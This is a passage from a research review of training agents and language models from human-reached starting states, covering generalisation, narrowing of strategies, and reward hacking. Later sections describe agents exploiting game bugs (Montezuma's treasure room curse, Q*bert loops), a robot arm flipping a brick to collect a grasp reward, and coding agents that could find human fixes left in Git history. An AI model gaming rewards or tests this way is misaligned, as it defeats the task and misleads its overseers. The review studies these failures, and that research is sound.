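If a model earns its rewards mainly when it has a prefix, it may learn to use the prefix well without learning to solve problems without one. Qu and colleagues ran an experiment that is relevant here. Instead of giving their usual instruction, they told the model to use the partial solution without repeating, paraphrasing or mentioning any of it, and to begin directly with the next step.

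Training with the changed instruction raised success on the guided problems but lowered pass@32 on the unguided ones. This fits the paper's argument that restating earlier steps helps the improvement carry over to unguided problems. A model that has to start at the next step is reinforced only for that step and later ones, so it gets less practice at reaching the point from which it can finish.

They also compared how the two trained models solved one problem without a prefix. The model trained with the usual instruction reused ideas from its guided attempts, such as considering the largest element of a set and looking for extreme cases. The model trained with the changed instruction took a different approach and mentioned one of the problem's conditions without using it. This is only one example, and the changed instruction may also have taught the model to recheck its work less in general,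 which would lower unguided success for a different reason.

The example also suggests that avoiding dependence has a drawback. Restating the prefix helped the model do without it, but also carried the human's approach into the unguided solutions. If that approach is poor, a trainer may have to choose between a model that needs the prefix and one that has absorbed its approach.

With shorter prefixes, the model has to find more of the solution itself. If the training mix also includes problems without a prefix, the model is rewarded for starting solutions on its own. Qu and colleagues use both methods. In games, a reverse curriculum removes the help in stages by moving the starting point earlier in the human demonstration.

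### Where the demonstration ends

Where a recording ends determines how far into a task the agent practises. In Montezuma's Revenge, this endpoint may have mattered more than the demonstrator's score. Ecoffet and colleagues used game knowledge to find routes that earned only 35,200 to 51,900 points, less than the human recording of Salimans and Chen, but all of these routes finished the third level, which the recording did not.

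Levels from the third on are nearly identical, apart from the displayed score and the timing of hazards such as laser beams. An agent that can finish the third level can therefore finish later levels in much the same way. The networks trained on these routes completed 49.7 levels on average before the time limit, although no route went beyond the third. Without the limit, the best run completed 1,441 levels in almost 29 hours of play. Ecoffet and colleagues believe that the human recording stopped too early for this kind of generalisation.

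Their explanation is plausible, but the comparison is not controlled. Salimans and Chen trained on one recording, while each Go-Explore run had ten routes and faced random repeats during training. A better test would train networks on the same ten routes, cut off shortly before the end of the third level.

An agent can also learn to keep playing after its demonstration ends. The Pitfall networks averaged 59,494 points, while the best of their shortened demonstrations scored 45,643. Ecoffet and colleagues consider this gap too large to come from small improvements along the demonstrated route.

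In their 2021 experiments, Ecoffet and colleagues deliberately extended the horizon. Once an agent had matched its demonstration, they let it continue for a random number of extra frames, ⌊e^(cX)⌋, where X is drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. For Atari games they set c = 7, which gives 33 frames or fewer about half the time and occasionally more than a thousand. For the robot that puts objects on shelves, c = 4 gives at most 54 extra steps. Because of these steps and a penalty of 1 for taking the object out again, the robot had to learn to leave the object securely in place. It would have had no incentive to do so if training had stopped as soon as it matched the demonstration.

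A demonstration can also bias the agent toward scoring points about as early as the demonstrator did. To save computation, the backward algorithm stops any attempt whose score is lower than the demonstrator's was 50 steps earlier. If the demonstrator had 100 points at step 20, the agent must have at least 100 at step 70. This rules out strategies that earn less at first and more later, even if they would finish with a much higher score. In Pitfall, the agent could also be cut off for losing a point that the demonstrator had lost too, so Ecoffet and colleagues let the agent fall up to 250 points behind.

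A trainer can reduce these effects by choosing recordings that end at a natural boundary, such as the end of a level. Dropping the time limits once the agent can play from the original start would allow slower strategies, although the agent may already have adopted the demonstrator's pace.

### Imitation and training from the original start

Imitation favours the demonstrator's actions, including the mistakes. In the third maze, Resnick and colleagues expect a cloned agent to follow the recording into the basin and do worse than Backplay. In another maze, with narrow passages, they expect a cloned agent to learn the best route but struggle on nearby squares, because the recording doesn't include them. An agent trained with resets visits those squares during practice.

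Resets also leave the agent freer to drop the demonstrator's wasted steps. Ecoffet and colleagues observed that training removed unnecessary actions from their routes, such as visits to dead ends. They attribute this to the discount factor, which favours earlier rewards.

In language models, imitation affects the model's writing style as well as its strategy. Qu and colleagues found that a model fine-tuned on human solutions for many passes memorised them, and its answers then varied so little that reinforcement learning had few alternatives to explore. When they stopped fine-tuning early, the model's output became erratic and did not reliably match either its earlier style or the human one. A prefix avoids these problems because the model trains only on text it has written itself.

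Training from the original start favours behaviour that earns reward soon or avoids an immediate loss. In Pitfall, treasures are rare, while many ordinary actions lose a few points. According to Ecoffet and colleagues, earlier algorithms learned to stand still or pace back and forth near the start. Bonuses for visiting new states counter this but introduce another bias. Agents trained with them often jump needlessly or turn aside into dead ends, because doing so once led to new states.

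In the 12-step maze, an agent trained from the original start is likely to find the better route, because it can find the shortcut by chance. In Pitfall, random exploration almost never reaches a treasure, and an agent trained from the original start ends up hardly moving. A bias towards a person's route is therefore a much smaller handicap in Pitfall than in the maze.

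## Does starting from human states narrow what a policy discovers?

A policy that practises along a person's route can become narrow in two ways. It may be competent only in states close to the recorded path (narrowing in place), or it may find fewer kinds of solution than it otherwise would (narrowing in strategy). A policy can have one problem without the other. A robot that can pick up a peg from anywhere on the table, but always with the same grasp, is narrow only in strategy. A game agent that improves on the demonstrator's route, but dies as soon as something pushes it off, is narrow in place.

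Either kind of narrowing is relative to some other way of training. A policy that finds only one solution from human states has still discovered more than a policy that starts from the original start and never earns a reward. We can attribute a difference between two policies to the start distribution only if the learning algorithm, the reward and the other training data are the same for both. Few published comparisons meet that condition.

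### Measures of narrowing

To test whether a trained policy succeeds only in states it has practised, researchers start it in other states and count its successes. They also disturb its actions partway through an episode, or give it new maps.

Narrowing in strategy is harder to measure, because someone has to decide when two solutions count as different. *DiscoDemo* uses the Vendi score, which estimates the effective number of distinct attempts in a set. For m attempts, the similarity of each pair, from 0 to 1, goes into a matrix K. If λᵢ are the eigenvalues of K/m, the score is

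VS = exp(−Σ λᵢ ln λᵢ).

Twenty identical attempts score 1, and twenty attempts with nothing in common score 20. If ten attempts follow one route and ten follow a completely different one, the score is 2. If the split is nineteen to one, the score is about 1.2.

A common measure of variety in a language model's output is the entropy of the next token, −Σ p ln p, where p is the probability of each possible token. Two equally likely tokens give an entropy of 0.69, but if one of them has a probability of 99.9%, the entropy is about 0.01. A model can raise its entropy by varying its wording without producing new ideas. When Qu and colleagues rewarded varied output, the model's writing became more random, but it could not solve many more problems.

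Pass@k with a large k is closer to a measure of discovery. If a model solves a problem with probability p on each attempt, its pass@k on that problem is 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ. A model that always solves half the problems and never solves the rest scores 50% however many attempts it gets. A model that solves every problem one time in ten has a pass@1 of 10% but a pass@64 of 99.9%. Reinforcement learning can make a model of the second kind more like the first, and Setlur and colleagues cite earlier work in which it lowered pass@k below the starting model's. But pass@k doesn't measure how many methods a model has for each problem, so a model with one can score as well as a model with ten.

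### Disturbing the Montezuma agent

The clearest sign that starting from human states can narrow where a policy works is the fragility of Salimans and Chen's Montezuma's Revenge agent. Its score fell from 74,500 to 10,000 with sticky actions and to 8,400 with 1% random actions, though a short wait at the beginning had little effect.

Unless randomness is added, most Atari games respond to the same actions in the same way every time, so an agent can score well by repeating a memorised sequence of actions, even if it ignores the screen. *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment* (2017), a paper on how to test Atari agents, introduced sticky actions to expose such agents. Sticky actions make the game repeat the agent's previous action at random.

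To show this, the paper includes an algorithm called the Brute, which stores everything it has tried as a tree of actions and screens. It follows the best sequence it has found so far, occasionally taking a random action to look for a better one. The table compares it with DQN, a standard algorithm that trains a neural network to choose actions from the screen.

| Game | Brute | Brute, sticky actions | DQN | DQN, sticky actions |
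|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asterix | 6,909 | 308 | 3,501 | 3,123 |
| Beam Rider | 1,132 | 428 | 4,687 | 4,552 |
| Freeway | 1.1 | 0.0 | 32.2 | 31.6 |
| Seaquest | 621 | 81 | 1,397 | 1,431 |
| Space Invaders | 1,432 | 148 | 673 | 687 |

The Montezuma agent lost 87% of its score, about as much as the Brute lost in Seaquest. However, both algorithms in the table had also trained with sticky actions, whereas the Montezuma agent encountered them only in the test. It coped with the initial waits, which change the game's timing and would make a simple memorised sequence fail. The agent was therefore reacting to the screen, but it did so reliably only near its usual route.

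These tests don't show how much of the weakness came from the human starts. *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment* reproduces an older experiment that compared two versions of one algorithm. The version that trained with some randomness did worse in undisturbed games but held up better under disturbances. Salimans and Chen's agent trained with little randomness, which could explain much of its fragility. A fair test would disturb an agent that had reached a similar score from the original start, but no such agent existed. Salimans and Chen believed that even their agent's disturbed scores, though below its best, were higher than any published before, including those of agents that had explored from the original start.

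### Human states as a test

Atari researchers have also used human-reached states as unfamiliar starting points for testing agents trained in the ordinary way. In *Massively Parallel Methods for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Nair, Srinivasan and colleagues (2015) trained a version of DQN on 49 games, with 100 copies of the agent playing in parallel. According to *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment*, they tested it from states sampled at random from a person's play. Many tests began well past the opening, so an agent couldn't rely on a memorised opening.

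This kind of test puts the agent in very different situations without interfering with its actions. But the game is still just as predictable once the episode begins, so methods like the Brute can still do well. The choice of states may also reflect the researcher's preferences, and scores from different starting states aren't comparable. For instance, a player can win 21 points in a full game of Pong, but not when the game starts near its end.

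The other common test begins with a random number of steps in which the agent does nothing. *Divergence-Augmented Policy Optimization* (2025) describes both tests and uses up to 30 idle steps in both training and testing. Idle steps are easy to add, but in some games, such as Freeway, they make no difference.

Testing a policy from human-reached states is a weak way to check whether training from such states narrowed what it discovered, because the test states may resemble the ones it practised from. Hosu and Rebedea's test had this weakness, since even its new checkpoints were states a person had reached. The game's original start would have been less familiar to their agent.

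### New maps and displaced objects

The 416 wins in 1,000 games that Resnick and colleagues' Pommerman agent achieved on ten new maps were unevenly spread. Its win rates fall into three groups:

- 85.3%, 84.1%, 81.6% and 79.5%
- 52.4%, 47.4% and 38.1%
- 22.6%, 20% and 18.3%.

In the last group, the agent won less than 25% of its games, the rate expected of a player no better than its opponents. The ten rates average 53% and the overall rate is 41.6%, so the figures are consistent only if the agent played more games on the harder maps. It had won at least 80% of its games on about half of its 100 training maps. It therefore kept most of its skill on some new maps and lost nearly all of it on others.

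Training from one recorded game per map might produce this pattern, but so might training on only 100 maps. Comparison with the agents trained from the original start can't separate the two explanations, because those agents had learned nothing significant even on the training maps. In the maze experiments, no method produced an agent that could solve new mazes, so the demonstrations can't have been the only cause of the failure there.

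In a more direct comparison for robots, Yin and colleagues took starting states from recorded demonstrations, disturbed them with forces of increasing strength, and measured how much of its success each policy retained. The policies trained with the demonstrations succeeded much less often even under small forces, while large forces barely affected the policy trained with OmniReset, which starts episodes from states that a program generates. The test should have favoured the policies trained with demonstrations, since the undisturbed states came from their training data.

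In a second test, Yin and colleagues tried 1,000 starting positions in the easier version of the table-leg task. The best demonstration method, which selects recorded states by success rate, did not succeed consistently even within the range of positions it had trained on. OmniReset succeeded throughout the area tested.

These two methods used the same learning algorithm, so the comparison nearly isolates the effect of the start distribution. But the starts differ both in the range of states they cover and in how training chooses among them. In another experiment, Yin and colleagues varied only the range of grasps in OmniReset's starting states. Narrower ranges slowed learning and lowered the success rate on the table-leg task. No person supplied states for any of these runs, so the result suggests that human recordings narrow a policy when they cover too small a range of states, and that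 a program's recordings with the same coverage would too.

### Moves the demonstrator never made

Resnick and colleagues' Pommerman agent learned to "throw" bombs, a style that they say no earlier competitor had shown, including the tree-search program that supplied the agent's demonstrations. They illustrate this with a recording of one game and don't report how often the agent threw bombs or whether doing so helped it win. The example still shows that an agent can start from another player's positions without being limited to that player's moves.

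The agents trained from the original start had learned not to lay bombs, and an agent that never lays a bomb can't discover how to throw one. In this game, starting from states along a recorded path therefore led to a wider range of strategies than starting from the beginning. The comparison isolates the effect of the starting states, since nothing else differed. However, a program played the demonstrated games, so the comparison doesn't involve human states.

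Salimans and Chen's agent is a similar example with a human recording. It used a reappearing key that the demonstrators hadn't known about. In both cases the agent found something new after starting in states the demonstrator had reached. These examples are weaker evidence about strategies that leave the recorded path near its beginning, like the shortcuts in Resnick and colleagues' third maze.

### Strategies in language models

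A prefix can state a strategy outright, so a model that continues from it might keep using that strategy. Setlur and colleagues tested this on two hard mathematics problems. For each, they trained a model only on guided versions of the problem, with prefixes cut from a single correct solution. They then counted how often the model's answers contained a keyword indicating a particular strategy.

In one problem, more than half of the prefixes mentioned the Erdős–Gallai theorem, which says when a list of numbers can describe how many connections each point in a network has. Before training, the model used the theorem in close to 90% of its answers when given a prefix. That share fell steadily during training, while a strategy based on a theorem of Dirichlet, which had appeared in less than 2% of answers, became more common. The model made the same shift when it attempted the problem without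 a prefix, although it had never trained on that version.

Setlur and colleagues suggest that the model abandoned the weaker strategy because guided attempts earn rewards more often, which gives the model more chances to learn which approach fails. They also found that their method, PrefixRL, took less computation than standard reinforcement learning to strengthen good strategies and discard poor ones.

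This is good evidence that a prefix doesn't lock a model into one approach, but it covers only two problems and relies on a keyword search. A model that exchanges one strategy for another also doesn't necessarily have more strategies than before. The prefixes also came from a model, whereas a person's solution might contain an idea that the model would almost never have produced. Such an idea could widen the model's range, or it could be so much better than the model's own ideas that the model stops using them.

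PrefixRL, which starts from correct solutions, kept most of the original entropy. Another model first learned to copy the same solutions and then trained with standard reinforcement learning. Copying immediately removed much of that model's entropy, and reinforcement learning reduced it further, to values as low as 0.01. Copying raised its pass@1 at first, but its pass@64 fell after about 100 steps of reinforcement learning.

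With PrefixRL, pass@32 on the original training problems kept rising, while it mostly levelled off with the competing methods. On AIME 2025, a mathematics competition outside the training set, PrefixRL's lead grew with the number of attempts, from 18 percentage points at pass@8 to 28 at pass@64. If PrefixRL had only made the model more consistent on problems it could already solve, the lead should have shrunk with more attempts.

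Setlur and colleagues also found that standard reinforcement learning improved the model's performance on a small group of training problems, probably those where it had an early lucky success, and left the rest almost unchanged. PrefixRL improved performance on a much larger share. They compared the methods after 200 training steps, not after equal computation. PrefixRL also used correct solutions that standard training lacked, so the comparison can't separate the effect of the starting points from the effect of the information in the solutions.

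The nearest evidence on human prefixes comes from POPE, by Qu and colleagues, in which adding guided problems raised pass@16 on both AIME and HMMT. Those results show no sign of narrowing, but 16 attempts is a fairly small number, and pass@16 doesn't measure whether the model used fewer methods on each problem.

### One solution or several on a robot arm

In *DiscoDemo*, a policy that worked backwards from 20 human demonstrations tended to settle on one direct solution. Across many successful attempts from the same starting position, the gripper's paths lay close together. This may be evidence that starting from human states narrows the strategies a policy finds.

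To widen them, *DiscoDemo* adds a reward for variety. At the beginning of each episode the system draws a random vector z and gives it to the policy as an extra input. At each step the policy earns

r = ⟨φ(s′) − φ(s), z⟩,

where φ is a learned summary of the state, s and s′ are the states before and after the step, and the brackets denote a dot product. The reward is high when the summary moves in the direction of z, so different vectors encourage different behaviour. The policy keeps this reward only if the episode succeeds. Without that condition, the reward for variety overwhelmed the reward for the task and the policy failed to learn.

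The researchers then used the Vendi score to measure diversity among successful attempts from one fixed scene, scoring 20 at a time. They also used it to measure coverage, scoring attempts from the full dataset 200 at a time, with the objects in different places. Averaged over the four tasks, *DiscoDemo* had the highest scores on both measures. In the cube-stacking task, however, a method that makes small changes to human demonstrations scored higher on both.

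The table shows how often a camera-based policy succeeded after learning from each kind of data.

| Task | Simulation, no variety reward | Simulation, with it | Real robot, no variety reward | Real robot, with it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Banana into bowl | 73% | 85% | 45% | 90% |
| Stacking a cube | 29% | 57% | 35% | 75% |
| Round peg | 39% | 61% | 45% | 80% |
| Second peg | 21% | 45% | 30% | 65% |

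In this experiment, narrowing the range of strategies also narrowed the range of states the policy could handle. A policy that had seen only one way to do the task had seen little that could help it recover when it drifted off course. Increasing the weight of the variety reward made the attempts more varied, but the camera-based policy succeeded most often at a middle weight. Across seven data sources, that policy's success had a rank correlation of 0.50 with coverage and 0.39 with diversity. With so few sources, these figures are only a rough guide.

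Both versions used the same human starts, so the experiment doesn't show that the starts caused the narrowness. The paper attributes it to the sparse reward, which gives a policy little incentive to find another solution once it has a reliable one. That would apply equally to a policy trained from the original start. Half of every training batch also came from the recorded demonstrations, which may also have contributed to the narrowness.

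The policy trained by reinforcement learning from human states settled on a single solution, but it found that solution itself rather than copying the demonstrators. It usually went straight to the goal, while policies trained on altered human recordings sometimes took an unnecessarily long way round the banana before grasping it, as a demonstrator had.

Yin and colleagues claim that varied starts keep policies from converging to "narrow, suboptimal behaviors". Their policies found solutions that nobody had specified. In the drawer task, the robot repeatedly flipped the drawer over and pushed it in instead of gripping it firmly. In the table-leg task, it pressed the leg against the table to get a better grip. Separate training runs on the same task could also produce quite different behaviour. In some runs on the peg task, the robot turned the peg by dropping it above the hole and grasping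 it again.

Variety between runs doesn't mean that any one policy can produce several solutions, and Yin and colleagues didn't count solutions within a policy. The dropping trick also needed precise timing and tended to fail on the real robot, so they trained several policies and chose the one that performed best with noise added to its actions. Their evidence that varied starts prevent narrowing is strong for place but only suggestive for strategy.

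### Go and chess with and without human games

People often cite AlphaGo Zero as proof that human data holds a system back. DeepMind's original AlphaGo first learned to predict the moves of human players, and a version of it beat the champion Lee Sedol in 2016. AlphaGo Zero learned only from games against itself, and in 2017 it beat that version 100 games to 0.

The result is weak evidence about human starts, because AlphaGo learned from human games by copying their moves. DeepMind also changed the neural network, its inputs and the search between AlphaGo and AlphaGo Zero. In a closer comparison, DeepMind trained a network of the new design to predict human moves. It predicted them better than AlphaGo Zero did, but played worse. This comparison still tests imitation, whereas a program that starts from a human position and then chooses its own moves doesn't have to play like a human.

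KataGo is a better test because it trains by self-play in a similar way and has used human positions as starts. It found three new moves in the Igo Hatsuyoron problem, so starting from human positions didn't stop it from improving on human play, though it might have found more without them. In ordinary Go, outside positions made no clear difference to KataGo's strength, but they supplied so little of the training data that any narrowing effect would have been hard to detect.

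Researchers have also made game programs more varied without using human positions. In 2023, Tom Zahavy and others at DeepMind extended AlphaZero, which applied AlphaGo Zero's approach to chess, into a group of players trained to play differently from one another. Together they solved twice as many of the hardest puzzles as AlphaZero. Like *DiscoDemo*, this project added an incentive for variety, so its success can't be attributed to a change in starting positions.

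## Do human starts make reward hacking less or more likely in games and robotics?

A policy that stays close to a demonstrated route explores less, so it may miss flaws in the reward. But resetting it to states humans reached can also put it near flaws it would have been unlikely to reach on its own.

### How the start could matter

Human starts can reduce hacking by making a sparse reward workable, so the trainer doesn't need a shaped one. In 2021, Ecoffet and colleagues described attempts to write dense rewards, which arrive at almost every step, as a common cause of reward hacking. In their example, a household robot rewarded for getting closer to a coffee machine might knock over furniture or drive through a wall to get there. A reward only for arriving has fewer terms to exploit, but it can still be inaccurate, and it wouldn't stop the robot from knocking over furniture either. In their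 own shelf task, Ecoffet and colleagues added a penalty for taking the object out again.

Human starts also shift practice towards places where intended play succeeds, such as the course in CoastRunners rather than the lagoon. Late starts often come with short time limits, which reduce the reward an agent can collect by looping. Suppose a loop earns 1 point per step, while finishing the task earns 100 points and ends the episode. Finishing earns twice as much as looping when 50 steps are left, but looping earns ten times as much as finishing when 1,000 are left. In the 2021 version of the backward algorithm, Ecoffet and colleagues limit most training episodes to the remaining length of the demonstration plus some extra frames. Late starts therefore favour finishing, but the incentive to loop grows as the start moves earlier and the time limit lengthens.

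On the other hand, a reset can bring the agent within reach of a flaw it would never have found. Suppose an untrained agent finds a flaw once in a million episodes from the original start, but once in ten from a late state in a demonstration. If a share β of N episodes begins in the late state, the expected number of times it finds the flaw is

N · [β/10 + (1 − β)/1,000,000].

In 100,000 episodes from the original start, the agent would find the flaw 0.1 times on average, so it will probably never find it. If 1% of the episodes begin in the late state instead, it would find the flaw about 100 times.

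An agent that exploits a flaw in training may not do so in normal use. If every route to the flaw passes through the late state, these figures imply that the untrained agent gets there from the original start once in 100,000 episodes. An agent that practises only from the late state could learn to exploit the flaw every time, yet almost never get the chance from the original start. A reverse curriculum removes this protection because it teaches the agent to reach the late state. If the agent gets there in 90% of its games, it can exploit the flaw in 90% of them.

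Resets also make intended success more common, so the outcome depends on how much reward each ending gives. Suppose that, starting from the late state, the agent reaches the intended ending in half of its attempts and earns 1 point, and exploits the flaw in a tenth of them and earns 10 points. The intended ending adds 0.5 points to the average return and the flaw adds 1, so training will probably strengthen the flaw more. If the flaw were worth only 2 points, it would add 0.2, and the agent might become reliable at the intended ending and rarely try the flaw again.

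The success test in Salimans and Chen's reverse curriculum compares only scores, so it does not protect against reward hacking. An attempt that matches the demonstrator's score by exploiting a flaw in the game still counts as a success and helps move the starting point earlier in the demonstration.

### Stacking bricks with and without shaped rewards

Popov, Heess and colleagues (2017), in *Data-efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dexterous Manipulation*, tested several rewards and several kinds of start on a task in which a simulated robot arm had to pick up a Lego brick and stack it on another within 150 steps (7.5 seconds). The sparse reward was 1 for every step on which the bricks were stacked. The shaped versions added 0.25 for holding the brick at least 3 cm above the table, then 0.125 for having the fingers close to the brick, and finally terms that rose smoothly as the arm approached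 the brick and then the stacking position.

The arm began with both bricks on the table, or sometimes with one already in its gripper. In another experiment, it began at points along the path of a controller that could already do the task. No person demonstrated the task, although Popov and colleagues suggest that a human could also supply such starting states.

| Reward | Bricks on the table | Brick sometimes in the gripper | Points on a controller's path |
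|---|---|---|---|
| Stacking only | No progress | No progress | Every run learned to stack |
| Plus holding | Learned to grasp, slowly | Some runs learned to stack | – |
| Plus reaching | Grasped sooner, did not stack | Better | – |
| Plus distances | Learned to stack | Faster and more reliable | – |

The arm learned without a shaped reward when episodes started from finely spaced states. Adding only starts with the brick already in the gripper wasn't enough for it to learn from the sparse reward, probably because it still had to discover grasping without being rewarded for it.

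Popov and colleagues ran into several unexpected failures while designing the shaped rewards. In one, the arm flipped the brick instead of lifting it, because the grasping reward used the wrong reference point on the brick. Flipping a brick can raise a point on its underside without the arm picking it up. In another, the arm gripped the brick in a way that made stacking impossible.

Popov and colleagues don't say where the episodes with the flipped brick began. They describe the flip when discussing shaped rewards, where the arm started with both bricks on the table, and introduce the other starts only afterwards. The flip is therefore good evidence that shaped rewards encourage reward hacking, but not that resets do. An arm that starts with the brick in its gripper already earns the grasping reward, so it would gain little by flipping the brick.

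In a third failure, the arm held on to the brick and didn't stack it, because it would stop earning the holding reward before the stacking reward began. Holding on for a whole episode would earn at most 150 × 0.25 = 37.5 points, while the policies that stacked reliably averaged over 100, but a beginner can still get stuck doing it. If a failed attempt loses the brick for good, letting go increases the expected score only when the arm succeeds more than a quarter of the time (ignoring the steps in between). Practice that starts with the brick already in the gripper can raise the success rate above that level. This may be why, in some runs with the holding reward, the arm learned to stack only when it had such starts.

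The simulated backflip in *DeepMimic* is a similar case, with states recorded from a person. When training episodes started at random points in the recording, the character learned to flip instead of making a small upright hop. The hop was unwanted but scored slightly less than the flip, so the starts helped the character move past it to the flip. They couldn't have helped in this way if the hop had scored more than the flip.

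In the brick experiment, Popov and colleagues probably used a shaped reward to train the controller that supplied the paths, since the sparse reward alone had failed from the original start. If so, they still had to design a shaped reward, and the controller could have passed on some of that reward's effects, such as an awkward grip. With a human demonstrator, they would not have needed the shaped reward.

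### A key that reappears

The Montezuma's Revenge agent trained from human-reached states used a key that its demonstrators hadn't known would come back. In a video of its play, the key reappears after 4 minutes and 25 seconds, and the agent then takes a different route from the demonstration. Salimans and Chen call this "a feature of the game that was unknown to us" in their paper. But *Learn RL policies on Atari by resetting from a demonstration*, a copy of the code's notes hosted by the GitHub user jperl, says the agent learns to "exploit a flaw in the emulator" to bring the key back.

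The label determines whether this counts as reward hacking. If the game's programmers meant the key to return, the agent had learned the game better than its demonstrator. Surprising the demonstrator wouldn't make the trick a hack, just as KataGo's new moves in the Igo Hatsuyoron problem weren't hacks. If an emulator bug makes the key return, the trick wouldn't work on a real Atari console. The agent would then resemble the simulated robot arm that turned a peg by pushing it against the back of the hole, a method that often failed on the real robot.

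The key could also return because of a mistake in the game's own code. The trick would then work on a console, and whether it counted as hacking would depend on whether the researchers wanted the highest possible score or ordinary good play. Someone could test whether the emulator is responsible by playing the original cartridge and waiting to see if the key returns. To tell a feature from a programming mistake, they would also need to know what the programmers intended.

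Whichever label applies, the resets probably made the discovery more likely. The key returns only after some time has passed, and an agent that dies in the opening rooms never sees it return. A saved state from several minutes into the recording already includes that playing time. But this case is not enough to estimate how often human starts lead to such discoveries. According to notes hosted by jperl, only one training run on the game converged, and the developers had to restart it from a checkpoint halfway through.

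### The treasure room curse

Go-Explore, which restarts from states it has reached itself, found a clearer flaw in the same game. Each level ends in a treasure room, and after a while the game moves the player on to the next level. But a bug known as the "treasure room curse" lets the player stay in the room indefinitely after a specific sequence of actions, while gems worth 1,000 points each keep appearing. Ecoffet and colleagues report that in the 2019 search with shrunken frames, the highest-scoring route exploited this bug in 51 of the 57 runs that solved the first level.

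Go-Explore's archive makes this kind of hacking likely because it keeps the highest-scoring route to each cell, and the score can always go higher in a room with endless gems. The search also saves the game in that room, so it can continue from there without repeating the difficult sequence that triggered the bug.

Before training neural networks in the second phase, Ecoffet and colleagues removed these routes by discarding every route that ended below the highest level in the archive. A player caught by the curse can't leave the treasure room, so a route that reached the second level can't have triggered the bug on the first. The filter would miss a route that triggered the bug on the highest level reached. It also depended on people noticing the bug and on level information that this version of the search didn't use.

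The second phase gives some evidence about starting close to a flaw. The five networks started practice from points along routes that passed through the first treasure room, and they earned reward for every point scored. But they solved the first level in 99.8% of tests, which they couldn't have done while caught by the curse. They may never have tried the exact sequence, or it may have been hard to learn because the game sometimes repeated their previous action.

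Salimans and Chen's agent probably passed through a treasure room as well. It beat its recording by only 3,000 points, the value of three gems, so it evidently didn't collect gems endlessly. Agents trained on routes that didn't use the bug seem not to have used it either, whether a person or a search produced the route. This evidence is weak because it comes from six trained networks and nobody tried training on the routes that used the bug.

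A human recording can also contain an exploit. In a forum thread for Atari players started by mckafka99 (2018), one player mentions the treasure room as a known way to run up the score in Montezuma's Revenge. A demonstrator who wanted a high score could have used it. The backward algorithm would then have started the agent in that room and required it to match a score that depended on the bug.

Changing where the search restarted also reduced the hacking. In the version with game knowledge, Ecoffet and colleagues favored restarts from cells on the highest level reached so far. The search then spent less time collecting gems on earlier levels and more time looking for new levels. All 50 runs solved at least seven levels, and none of the highest-scoring routes used the bug, so the researchers didn't need the filter. The game's reward was the same in both versions, but the definition of a cell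 also differed, so the restart rule may not explain the whole reduction.

Reaching further into the game also exposed a flaw that no earlier algorithm had scored enough to trigger. The score display rolls over at one million, and the software that connects learning algorithms to Atari games recorded this as a reward of −1 million. An agent trained with this error would have had a reason to stop just short of a million points. Ecoffet and colleagues corrected it for their 2021 experiments.

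### Q*bert from the original start

An agent can also find such flaws without any resets. In *Back to Basics*, Chrabaszcz, Loshchilov and Hutter (2018) trained networks to play Atari games with an evolution strategy, which improves a network by trying random changes to it. In each round, it made 798 slightly different copies of the current network and played one game with each. It then combined the 50 best into the next network, giving higher scorers more weight. Every game began at the original start, with up to 30 steps of doing nothing.

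In Q*bert, the player hops between platforms to change the colour of each one. One network completed the first level and then jumped around seemingly at random. The platforms began to blink and the score rose to nearly a million, but the game didn't move on to the second level. Although 22 of the network's 30 test games ended with a low score, it still averaged 263,242 points, while the other two networks trained with the same settings averaged 16,673 and 5,137.

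Another network found a loop that didn't need this bug. It waited until an enemy was next to it, then jumped off the edge, and the enemy followed. The network lost a life, but killing the enemy earned enough points for an extra life, so it could keep repeating the trick. Chrabaszcz and colleagues observed that it stopped trying to complete the level.

Players in the thread started by mckafka99 discussed whether the blinking platforms were an emulator fault. One reported reproducing the bug on his own console and posted a video, which suggests that it is in the game itself. Another recognised it from years of playing, though he had always died before he could exploit it. He also described luring an enemy off the edge to collect unlimited points. People had therefore found both kinds of exploit independently, so a recording of a skilled Q*bert player might include one.

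Both networks found their exploits on the first level, which an agent can reach without help, so human starts would have done little to make the exploits easier to reach. Starts on later levels might even have reduced the hacking by giving the networks more practice outside the first level, but Chrabaszcz and colleagues didn't test this.

The lack of a cap on rewards may also have mattered. Many Atari algorithms cap each reward during training, so that a large bonus counts no more than a small one. Chrabaszcz and colleagues didn't, and they believe this drew their agents towards high-reward behaviour, sometimes at the expense of the main aim. In Alien, for example, one agent picked up an item that made it invincible and then waited where new enemies appeared to collect points for killing them.

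The version of Go-Explore that doesn't load saved games also found an unintended tactic in Montezuma's Revenge. Losing a life carried no penalty, so the agent learned to sacrifice lives to get past hazards or return quickly to a room's entrance. It then often reached the treasure room on its last life, where a bug in the Atari software kept it from advancing to the next level. Ecoffet and colleagues therefore ended its episodes at the first death. Here too, each episode began at the original start, although the agent followed routes from its archive.

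### Changing only the start

These studies show that agents can exploit flaws with or without resets, but not how much human starts change the rate of hacking, because none of them counted hacks while changing only the start. The brick and backflip experiments compared different starts with the same reward, but measured how well the agents scored. The Atari cases also differ in their learning algorithms, time limits and treatment of rewards, so the difference between 51 out of 57 runs in Go-Explore and one network out of three in Q*bert doesn't show that self-reached starts cause more hacking.

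A direct test could use a game with a planted flaw. Researchers would train one group of agents from the original start, one from human-reached states and one from states the agents had reached themselves, with the same algorithm, reward and amount of practice. They would then test every agent from the original start and count how many used the flaw. Running the experiment once with the flaw on the recorded human route and once with it far away would show whether human starts do more to expose flaws or to keep agents away from them.

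Researchers would also have to report how well each agent played. An agent that never leaves the first room can't exploit a flaw in the last one, so counting only hacks would make it look safer than an agent that can finish the game.

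## Do human starts make reward hacking less or more likely in language models?

Unlike a saved game, the starting state of a coding task sometimes contains what people did afterwards. Many training tasks for coding agents come from bugs that people reported and fixed in public software projects. The trainer restores the project to a point before the fix, gives the model the bug report, and rewards it if its repair passes hidden tests. Every episode therefore begins in a human-reached state, which in these tasks is also the original start. The fix that people later wrote may still be somewhere on the machine.

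### Fixes left in the project

Programmers usually track changes with Git, which stores a project as a series of snapshots called commits. *Coding or Cheating?* (Gui, 2026) explains that returning to an old commit doesn't delete the later ones. They stay on the disk until Git clears them out, and by default it keeps recent ones. A simulator reset can go wrong by not restoring enough of the state, but the problem with this kind of reset is that the later commits remain.

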